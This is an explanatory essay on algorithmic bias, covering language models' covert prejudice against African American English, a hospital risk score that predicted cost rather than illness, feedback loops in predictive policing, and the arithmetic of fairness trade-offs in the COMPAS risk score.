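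Even when the prompt was in the dialect, all the models favoured a reply in mainstream English. But when Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans, respondents tended to prefer mainstream English from a chatbot in formal settings and were more open to the dialect in casual ones. Above all, they wanted to choose between the two. The loss of accuracy therefore seems a clearer harm than the preference for mainstream replies, at least when a chatbot is answering a question.

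A model's choice of dialect matters more when it continues or edits the user's own words. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests six open models on 17,479 tweets and their translations into mainstream English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The preference for mainstream English was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Across all the tweets, the mainstream continuation was more predictable to every model, but another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote those continuations, and text from one language model may be easy for others to predict in any dialect.

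In the same tests, the researchers had each model label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. To allow for faulty translation, they had Gemini translate the mainstream version back into the dialect, and counted only tweets for which both dialect versions got the same label. In the four most consistent models, the mainstream version got a different label for 13% to 21% of these tweets. The figures for the other two were 42% and 48%, but those models labeled the two dialect versions differently roughly half the time, so much of their inconsistency probably had nothing to do with dialect. These percentages also don't show whether the dialect made a tweet seem more negative.

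### Judged by a tweet

The best-known study of what language models associate with African American English is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The team gave language models a tweet in African American English or in mainstream English, without mentioning race, and had them complete a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be". One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy".

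For each possible word *x*, such as "lazy", the team calculated

*q*(*x*) = average of ln [ P(*x* | dialect tweet) / P(*x* | mainstream tweet) ]

over 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the dialect tweet and 1% after the other, the logarithm is about 0.69. A value of zero means that dialect made no difference. The team also compared 2,000 tweets in each dialect that did not match in meaning, and got similar results.

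The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans picked the words they thought best described various ethnic groups. The language-model study covered 12 models from five families, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five words most strongly linked to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which had also been among the top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so the stereotypes were not simply a response to non-standard English. Tweets with more features of African American English produced stronger stereotypes.

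When the team named race openly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described Black people only with favourable words, such as "brilliant", but the words they linked most strongly to the dialect were all unfavourable. To see the effect of post-training, the team compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had not been trained on human feedback. The scores below are averages for each model's top five words, on a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable).

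| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names Black people | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains a tweet in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback greatly improved the models' open descriptions but hardly changed their hidden associations. The chatbots that passed explicit tests of bias but failed word association tests showed a similar pattern. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out and train against open racism because they know about it, while the usual feedback data contains no examples that teach equal treatment of the two dialects. Their comparison found no significant difference in covert prejudice between models with and without human feedback, although at one point they write that models with it show more. Larger models showed more covert prejudice than smaller ones, even though they processed African American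 English better.

The paper's most quoted claim is that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had ever recorded in people. This compares answers to different questions, because the people chose words for African Americans as a group, whereas the models completed sentences about the author of a tweet. When asked about the group, four of the five model families were more favourable than people had ever been. To test the claim fairly, researchers would need to ask people to judge the same tweets.

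### Jobs and sentences

Hofmann and colleagues next tested whether the associations affected decisions by having the models match writers with 84 occupations. The models associated the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, and least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. Among the jobs with a known prestige rating, those more strongly linked to the dialect tended to have lower prestige, though this relationship accounted for only about 19% of the variation.

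In the first of two imaginary trials, the models had to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime. The only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, unrelated to any crime. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in mainstream English. In the second trial, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to sentence them to life or death. They chose death 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for mainstream English. This gap appeared in every model family except T5, where one of the smaller versions did not show it.

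The difference in these percentages between the dialects is meaningful, but the percentages themselves don't show how often a model would sentence someone to death. Before counting a decision, the team adjusted the probability of each outcome for the probability the model gave it with no tweet at all. A model that gave "death" a probability of 10% without a tweet and 12% with one could therefore count as choosing death, even though it still gave "life" a far higher probability.

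One objection is that no court decides a murder case on a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues concede that they constructed the tasks, but reply that further evidence would have made it impossible to isolate the effect of dialect. They add that companies already use AI to select staff, in some cases by analysing applicants' social media posts. Their reply justifies the experiment as a test of cause, since only the dialect differed between the matched tweets, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the harm in practice. A model with a full case file or a list of qualifications might give the dialect much less weight. The danger seems greatest where the writing itself is being judged, as in screening posts or marking essays.

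### Newer models and direct comparison

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study on three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets and asked the models for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. Their main measure was Cohen's *d*, an effect size much like the one for word lists. It is the average difference between the two ratings in each pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

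When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the mainstream version more favourably on every trait, though often only slightly. The gaps were largest for how articulate, coherent and sophisticated a tweet was, with *d* between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness. A model might give lower ratings on these traits for informal spelling alone, which would be a milder fault than rating the author as unintelligent. But the intelligence ratings also favoured mainstream English, and informal spelling is a poor reason to rate someone as less intelligent.

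Most gaps grew when the models saw both tweets together. In DeepSeek-V3, *d* rose by an average of 52%. Kondapally and colleagues note that employers also compare candidates when shortlisting, so tests with single texts may understate the problem. But real candidates differ in many ways, while these tweets said the same thing, so the model had little besides dialect to base different scores on. The effects of direct comparison were smaller in other versions of Llama.

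When the models saw tweets side by side, telling them which dialect each tweet was in widened the gaps further in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who had found open prejudice weaker than hidden prejudice. The two results can both be true, because Hofmann's prompts for open prejudice named Black people and contained no tweet, whereas Kondapally's added the name of a dialect to text already written in it. When the models saw single tweets, the label reduced the gaps in Llama and DeepSeek-V3.

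In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two newer open models responded differently to users who stated their race than to users who only wrote in a dialect. They also found that the dialect users did not always get worse service.

Attempts to repair the bias have partly succeeded. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* recorded a model's internal activity for thousands of tweets in African American and mainstream English, averaged the difference, and added a small amount of it back while the model was running, without retraining. After a dialect text, Phi-4 chose the dialect continuation 58% of the time, up from 39%, with little effect on its mainstream English. The method changes which dialect a model tends to write, but the tests did not cover how it judges the speaker.

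Kondapally and colleagues tried to change the judgements themselves by training Llama to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the mainstream version. When Llama rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions shrank for about half the traits. When it compared them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for the other eight, including intelligence and laziness.

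## A hospital programme that predicted cost instead of illness

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a programme that American hospitals were already using to decide which patients should get extra care, so they did not have to invent trials as Hofmann and colleagues did. The programme had learned from insurance claims, and race was not one of its inputs. Black patients were still considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the maker had trained the programme to predict how much patients would cost, not how ill they would be.

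### How the score chose patients

Many hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. The programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating treatment. They are expensive, so places are limited. Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they try to predict who those patients will be.

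The program's risk score was a prediction of each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It was based on a year of claims, including the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. At the hospital in the study, anyone who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became a candidate for enrolment. For anyone above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information to their primary-care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

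Cost was a conventional target. Insurers record it precisely, sicker people usually cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost. Industry estimates suggest that health systems apply such tools, including but not limited to this product, to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues do not name the product's maker.

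Even so, total cost was a questionable target for this type of programme. Care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A developer could reasonably have chosen to predict only the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Cost is a poor measure of illness here because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $2,250 for a Black patient, and that the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. If a white patient and a Black patient each have four conditions, the programme correctly predicts $12,000 for the white patient and $9,000 for the Black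 patient, so only the white patient gets a place. The Black patient would need a fifth condition to qualify. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both predictions are already right.

Write *R* for the score, *C* for the next year's cost and *H* for the patient's illness in that year. The score is equally accurate for both groups, or calibrated, as a forecast of cost if

E[*C* | *R*, Black] = E[*C* | *R*, white],

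where E means the average. A hospital looking for the sickest patients needs the same equation to hold with *H* in place of *C*. If Black patients cost less at every level of illness, a score that satisfies the equation for cost will generally fail it for illness.

To check both, Obermeyer and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared each score with the patient's costs and health in the year the score was meant to predict.

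| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same costs, so a check of how accurately the program predicted costs would have found little wrong. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

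Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients who also had the same specific illnesses, so the mix of illnesses explains only about a third of the original gap. Lack of insurance can't explain the rest, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and to discrimination and distrust. They cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to a Black or white doctor, took up more of the recommended preventive care if the doctor was Black. In the hospital's records, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients but nearly twice as many emergency visits.

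The program reproduced a gap in spending without exaggerating it, to use the distinction applied to word embeddings and image generators. The harm came from using a forecast of spending as a measure of need.

### How many places were at stake

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated what this share would be without the bias by simulating swaps. They replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the next two candidates were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%.

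This is the study's best-known figure, but it is probably higher than a better program would produce. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year itself, which a program has to predict in advance. They also never brought in a sick white patient from below the threshold, as a ranking by illness alone would have done. The team's other experiment gives a more realistic figure. The team trained three new programs on two-thirds of the data, using the same method and again excluding race, and changed only the target. They then looked at the highest-scoring 3% of the remaining patients.

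| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected. The hospital would lose little by switching, because the patients selected for illness account for less of total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, the part that care management can reduce.

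The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The team's test indicates that chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

### Why this harm could be measured

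Outside researchers usually see only a commercial program's output. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the inputs, the target and the patients' later costs. They tested construct validity directly by comparing the score with the illness it was supposed to represent, using blood tests and other health records that were separate from the program's forecast.

Simpler audits would have missed the problem. As with the invented bank, a paired test that changed only race would have found no difference. Comparing selection rates would even have suggested that the programme favoured Black patients, who accounted for about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the automatic selections. That works out at roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients selected in a year. Only the health records show that the gap should have been larger, given Black patients' greater need.

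The study counts a chronic condition only if it was diagnosed, so patients who see doctors less often may have illnesses missing from their health records. If these unrecorded illnesses were more common among Black patients, the study understates the bias.

Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier research to translate the differences in blood pressure and diabetes between Black and white patients with equal scores into differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively. The study did not count deaths, so these percentages indicate how much sicker the Black patients were, not how many of them died for lack of a place. Estimating those deaths would require knowing how much the programme helps each patient, and the study adopted the usual assumption that the sickest benefit most.

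The figures don't measure pain, fear or the strain on families. The study mentions trust only as a possible reason why Black patients received less care, although a score that misses sick people could also damage trust. The study also doesn't show whether the score widened the racial gap in care, because it didn't compare the results with how doctors would have filled the places without the score.

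### A new target

The team then contacted the program's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Next, the researchers and the maker kept the program's inputs and training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

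This result came from a test on stored data, so it shows that the ranking improved but not that anyone's health did. In 2019 the team was working unpaid with the programme's maker to put a better target into a future version. The remedy also depends on having a better target. A hospital can count illnesses, but a police force has no comparably direct measure of crime to use instead of arrests.

The same mistake can arise whenever a hospital predicts something convenient. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a program that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could focus on those likely to leave soon. It learned that patients from poorer zip codes tended to stay longer, which would have directed help away from them. The hospital abandoned the program before use. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this kind of error label bias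 and recommends asking whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The checklist also mentions a stroke model that used colon cancer screening as a predictor. Screening has no bearing on strokes, but it identifies people who use a lot of health care.

An algorithm with a better-chosen purpose can make care fairer. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses one that Pierson and colleagues developed to remedy disparities in the diagnosis of pain.

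Much recent reform has focused on tools that do use race as an input. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from them. The cost score had no race variable to remove, so this reform would not have changed it. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers criteria for when a model should keep race or ancestry as a variable. It also notes that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

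### What US law requires

A tool has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but harms a protected group much more than others. The cost score fits this description, and nothing in the study suggests that the score's maker intended to disadvantage anyone. US law has recently become less favourable to complaints about disparate impact.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, which include most hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) long applied it to practices with discriminatory effects, known as disparate impact, as well as to intentional discrimination. On 23 July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect. It argued that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination and that the old provisions encouraged hospitals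 to balance patients by race to avoid trouble with regulators. NHeLP, a health-law advocacy group, had objected to a similar Justice Department rule because disparate-impact protections let people challenge unequal outcomes without proving intent. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, but the disparities in the cost score would probably not be enough to prove it, since there was an ordinary business reason for choosing to predict cost.

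A separate law, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, forbids discrimination in health programmes. A 2024 rule requires organisations covered by the law to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI and other decision tools in patient care (The Salus Group, *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*). A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but HHS (2026) says the judgment concerned gender identity, not decision tools.

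Courts have not settled whether Section 1557 lets patients sue over unintended effects. People with HIV raised the question in *CVS v. Doe*, a case about an insurance plan that made them get their medicines by mail order. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, and CHLPI (2025), a health-law centre at Harvard, says this left the question open. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a health-policy foundation, argues that Section 1557 adopted the disparate-impact test.

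Hospitals will also be entitled to less information about the tools they buy. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, such as its intended population, training data, validation and known risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a rule finalised on 26 October 2026 removes this requirement and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect in stages from late December. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the government cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change.

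The disclosures might not have revealed the flaw in the cost score, because its accuracy figures would have looked good for both races. A buyer would have had to ask what the program was predicting. Hospitals can still ask vendors this before they buy, and Runquist provides sample contract clauses and a checklist for doing so.

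## Arrest records used to predict crime

Police files contain only the crimes that someone reported or an officer discovered. Nobody has a list of the rest, so developers can't switch to a better measure the way hospitals can replace cost with recorded illness. Developers have still used these files to predict crime, telling police where to patrol and judges which defendants are likely to be arrested again.

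### Drug arrests in Oakland

Police records depend partly on where officers spend their time and on whether residents trust them enough to call. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined how much this matters for drug crime in Oakland, California. They built a simulated population with the same make-up as the city's and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each area took drugs. The estimated rate was fairly even across the city and similar for all races. But West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, where residents are mostly poor and non-white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

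National survey rates may not match Oakland's exactly, and some people hide their drug use in surveys. But these errors could hardly produce a 200-fold difference.

Lum and Isaac then gave the police data to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to the Los Angeles police and other departments. The algorithm comes from earthquake research and treats crimes somewhat like tremors, each of which makes aftershocks nearby more likely. The predicted crime rate in a small area at time *t* is

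λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where μ is the area's background rate, *t*ᵢ is the time of each earlier recorded crime, θ is how much one crime raises the forecast, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. Race isn't an input. Even so, if police had followed the forecasts throughout 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. For people of other races the rate was 1.5 times that of white residents. Lum and Isaac conclude that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

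In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac let the forecasts affect the records. They assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger share of crime in the places it had already targeted. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can arise but not how fast one would grow in a real city.

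### How two equal districts drift apart

Suppose that districts A and B have exactly the same amount of crime. The police make ten patrols a week, and every patrol finds and records one crime wherever it goes. Because of past habits, the files start with 12 crimes in A and 8 in B. What happens next depends on how the police use the files:

| Recorded crimes, A–B (A's share) | Patrols in proportion to the records | Eight of ten patrols to the district with more records | All ten patrols to that district |
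|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12–8 (60%) | 12–8 (60%) | 12–8 (60%) |
| Week 1 | 18–12 (60%) | 20–10 (67%) | 22–8 (73%) |
| Week 2 | 24–16 (60%) | 28–12 (70%) | 32–8 (80%) |
| Week 3 | 30–20 (60%) | 36–14 (72%) | 42–8 (84%) |

If police patrol each district in proportion to its recorded crime, the original error stays the same in percentage terms, and A will always appear to have 50% more crime than B. If they concentrate on the district that looks worse, the error grows, much as the cut-off at the invented bank exaggerated the loan officers' prejudice.

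Chance can start the feedback loop even when two districts have equal crime records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls, each standing for a recorded crime in one of two districts. Every day a single officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

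Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each district and every visit turns up a crime. On the first day, A has a 50% chance of a visit. If the officer goes there, A has two of the three balls, so its chance on the second day is 67%. After a second visit to A, its chance is 75%. The probability that all three visits go to A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and the same is true of B. So half the time, one district has four recorded crimes after three days and the other has one. If the officer tossed a coin each morning instead, this would happen only a quarter of the time.

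In the long run the urn settles at a fixed split, which depends on luck and on the starting records. If each district starts with one ball, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely, but if they start with hundreds, the split stays close to where it began. In both cases, no one could tell from the data that the districts are the same.

If crime differs even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Let a visit find a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, and let *x* be B's share of the balls. The probability that the next ball belongs to B is

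0.11*x* / [0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)],

which is always greater than *x*. A share of 50% pulls in new records at 52.4%, a share of 52.4% pulls them in at 54.8%, and so on. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with every patrol, although it has only 52.4% of the crime.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tested a predictive policing model on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The city's two busiest districts had 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Estimates of actual drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

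Residents' calls weaken the loop, because people can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports don't remove the error entirely, but their formula implies that reports can greatly reduce it. If reported crime gets half the weight, and people report crime in proportion to how much there is, district B settles at about 54% of the records instead of 100%. The loop is therefore dangerous mainly for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession. This result depends on accurate reporting, however, and in a simulation of PredPol's algorithm the forecasts remained unreliable even with many reports.

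Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often they patrol the area. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, officers might find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, even though the districts have equal crime rates. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine in each. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true crime rates. The method corrects for how often officers visit a district but not for how they police it. If they search people more readily in A, the remaining records will still be wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may fail in such conditions.

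Changes in police behaviour can greatly alter the records. *After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland's Police Reform Offers New Hope* (Eberhardt, 2026) reports that stops of Black civilians in Oakland fell by 43% after the police department introduced new policies and training. An algorithm that treated stops as a measure of crime would have recorded this as a large fall in crime among Black residents.

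### The Los Angeles field trial

PredPol told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it excluded drug crime from its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) points out that the Oakland study did not examine any predictions that police had received. The study shows what the algorithm does with badly skewed data, and PredPol's defence was that it used better data.

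Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, tested the algorithm on real patrols. Brantingham and Mohler disclose in the paper that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 target areas, each 500 by 500 feet. The algorithm picked the areas on some days, chosen at random, and a police analyst picked them on the others, without the officers knowing which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report.

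The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts'. Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. Within the target areas, there were roughly twice as many arrests when the algorithm chose the areas, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions, but in the third, Foothill, they were 8.5% on algorithm days and 14.9% on analyst days. Crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', though the difference was too uncertain to prove that the algorithm was better.

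This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more racially skewed than the analysts did, but it can't show that either was fair. The trial would find no difference if both sent officers to neighbourhoods that the police had always watched too closely. The paper makes the same point about arrests in general, and adds that it had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

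The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion in the records could affect both kinds of map. No division took part for more than eight months. The algorithm also learned from reported property crime, so any loop should have been weak. Brantingham and colleagues accept that forecasts based on arrests, or on offences that police enforce at their discretion, might be worse. Their results are therefore compatible with the Oakland simulation, and together they suggest that the type of crime in the data matters more than the choice of algorithm.

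### A risk score for defendants

Northpointe's COMPAS software rates individual defendants. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county's judges used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, called the software biased against Black people. They had obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later court records. A defendant counted as a repeat offender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives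 the counts behind these figures, in which "flagged" means a medium or high score:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Not arrested again, but flagged (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Arrested again, but not flagged (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |

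ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Among people whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those whom police arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

Northpointe pointed to the last row. A flag indicated nearly the same risk for both races, so a judge had no reason to treat a flagged Black defendant differently from a flagged white one. Other critics of ProPublica found that individual scores also corresponded to similar risks in both groups.

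*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year dataset included too many repeat offenders, an error neither side had noticed. Correcting it lowered the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also affects the last row of the table, but it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

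Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sets of figures are connected by arithmetic. For any group, let

- *p* be the base rate, the share of the group that police arrest again;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people whom police arrest again;
- FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of people arrested again whom the tool did not flag;
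- FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of people not arrested again whom the tool did flag.

In a group of *N* people, police arrest *pN* again, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which gives *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags in total. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people whom police do not arrest again gives

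FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Take a tool with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, and two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Arrested again and flagged | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
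| Flagged but not arrested again | 150 | 90 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of repeat offenders in each. But among people who do not reoffend, those in the group with the higher reoffending rate are more than twice as likely to be flagged.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. It considered three conditions. First, the scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 40% of the people given a 40% risk are arrested again. Second, people who are arrested again should have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who are not arrested again should also have the same average score in both groups.

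A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Call the last two averages *s*₁ and *s*₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

*p* = *p**s*₁ + (1 − *p*)*s*₀, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *s*₀/(1 − *s*₁).

If *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the same for both groups, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *s*₁ is 1, *s*₀ is 0 and the fraction has no value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can all hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a panel of judges wouldn't avoid the problem.

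### Choosing a number

The two sides preferred figures that matter to different people. A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to be arrested again, while a defendant who would stay out of trouble wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway. ProPublica made this point in its reply to Northpointe, contrasting the company's customers with the people the software wrongly classified.

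Equalising one measure across races makes another worse. According to Chouldechova, equalising COMPAS's false positive rates while keeping its flags as reliable for Black defendants as for white ones would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to be arrested, up from 28%. An alternative is to use a different cut-off for each race, but then a flag would no longer mean the same thing for both. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the better choice, though a court in the United States would probably treat it as intentional discrimination.

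The false positive rate is also an indirect measure of harm, because it can fall while harm rises. In the example above, suppose police arrest another 500 harmless people from the group with the higher base rate, and the tool gives them all low scores. The false positive rate for that group falls from 30% to 15%, but the 150 people wrongly flagged are no better off, and 500 more people have been arrested needlessly.

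Choosing the cut-off for a risk score is also a moral decision. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a repeat offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. At a ratio of 15, it is worth flagging 14 people who would not reoffend to catch one who would. Data alone cannot establish this ratio, because it depends on how much a person's liberty is worth compared with a stranger's safety. Anyone who calls a score fair based on a single figure has made a similar judgement, even if they don't say so.

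All these figures have the same weakness as the Oakland data, because they count arrests rather than crimes. The recorded base rates in the table, 50% and 30%, could arise even if 60% of each group committed another crime. This would happen if police caught five in six of the offenders in one group and half of those in the other. A score that passed Northpointe's test would then reproduce a difference in policing.

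Nobody knows how much of the real gap in Broward County arose this way. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics then available, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. The distortion is probably worst for drug offences, given the evidence from Oakland, and smaller for violent crimes that victims report.

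### Algorithms compared with judges

None of this shows that judges would do better without a tool. The best case for prediction comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). To compare an algorithm with judges, the team had to deal with missing data, because nobody can find out what a defendant kept in jail would have done after release. This is called the selective labels problem. Police have a similar problem if they never patrol a district, because they can't know what crime patrols would have found there.

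Their solution relied on some judges being stricter than others and on cases reaching them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. The team can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and remove the ten that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 80, the same number as the strict judge released, and the team can compare how the two groups behaved.

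In a simulation based on New York City cases, the algorithm could cut crime (which here includes missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could make such gains while also reducing racial disparities among the people in jail. For a defendant who would otherwise have spent months in jail, being released matters more than whether the score meets every definition of fairness.

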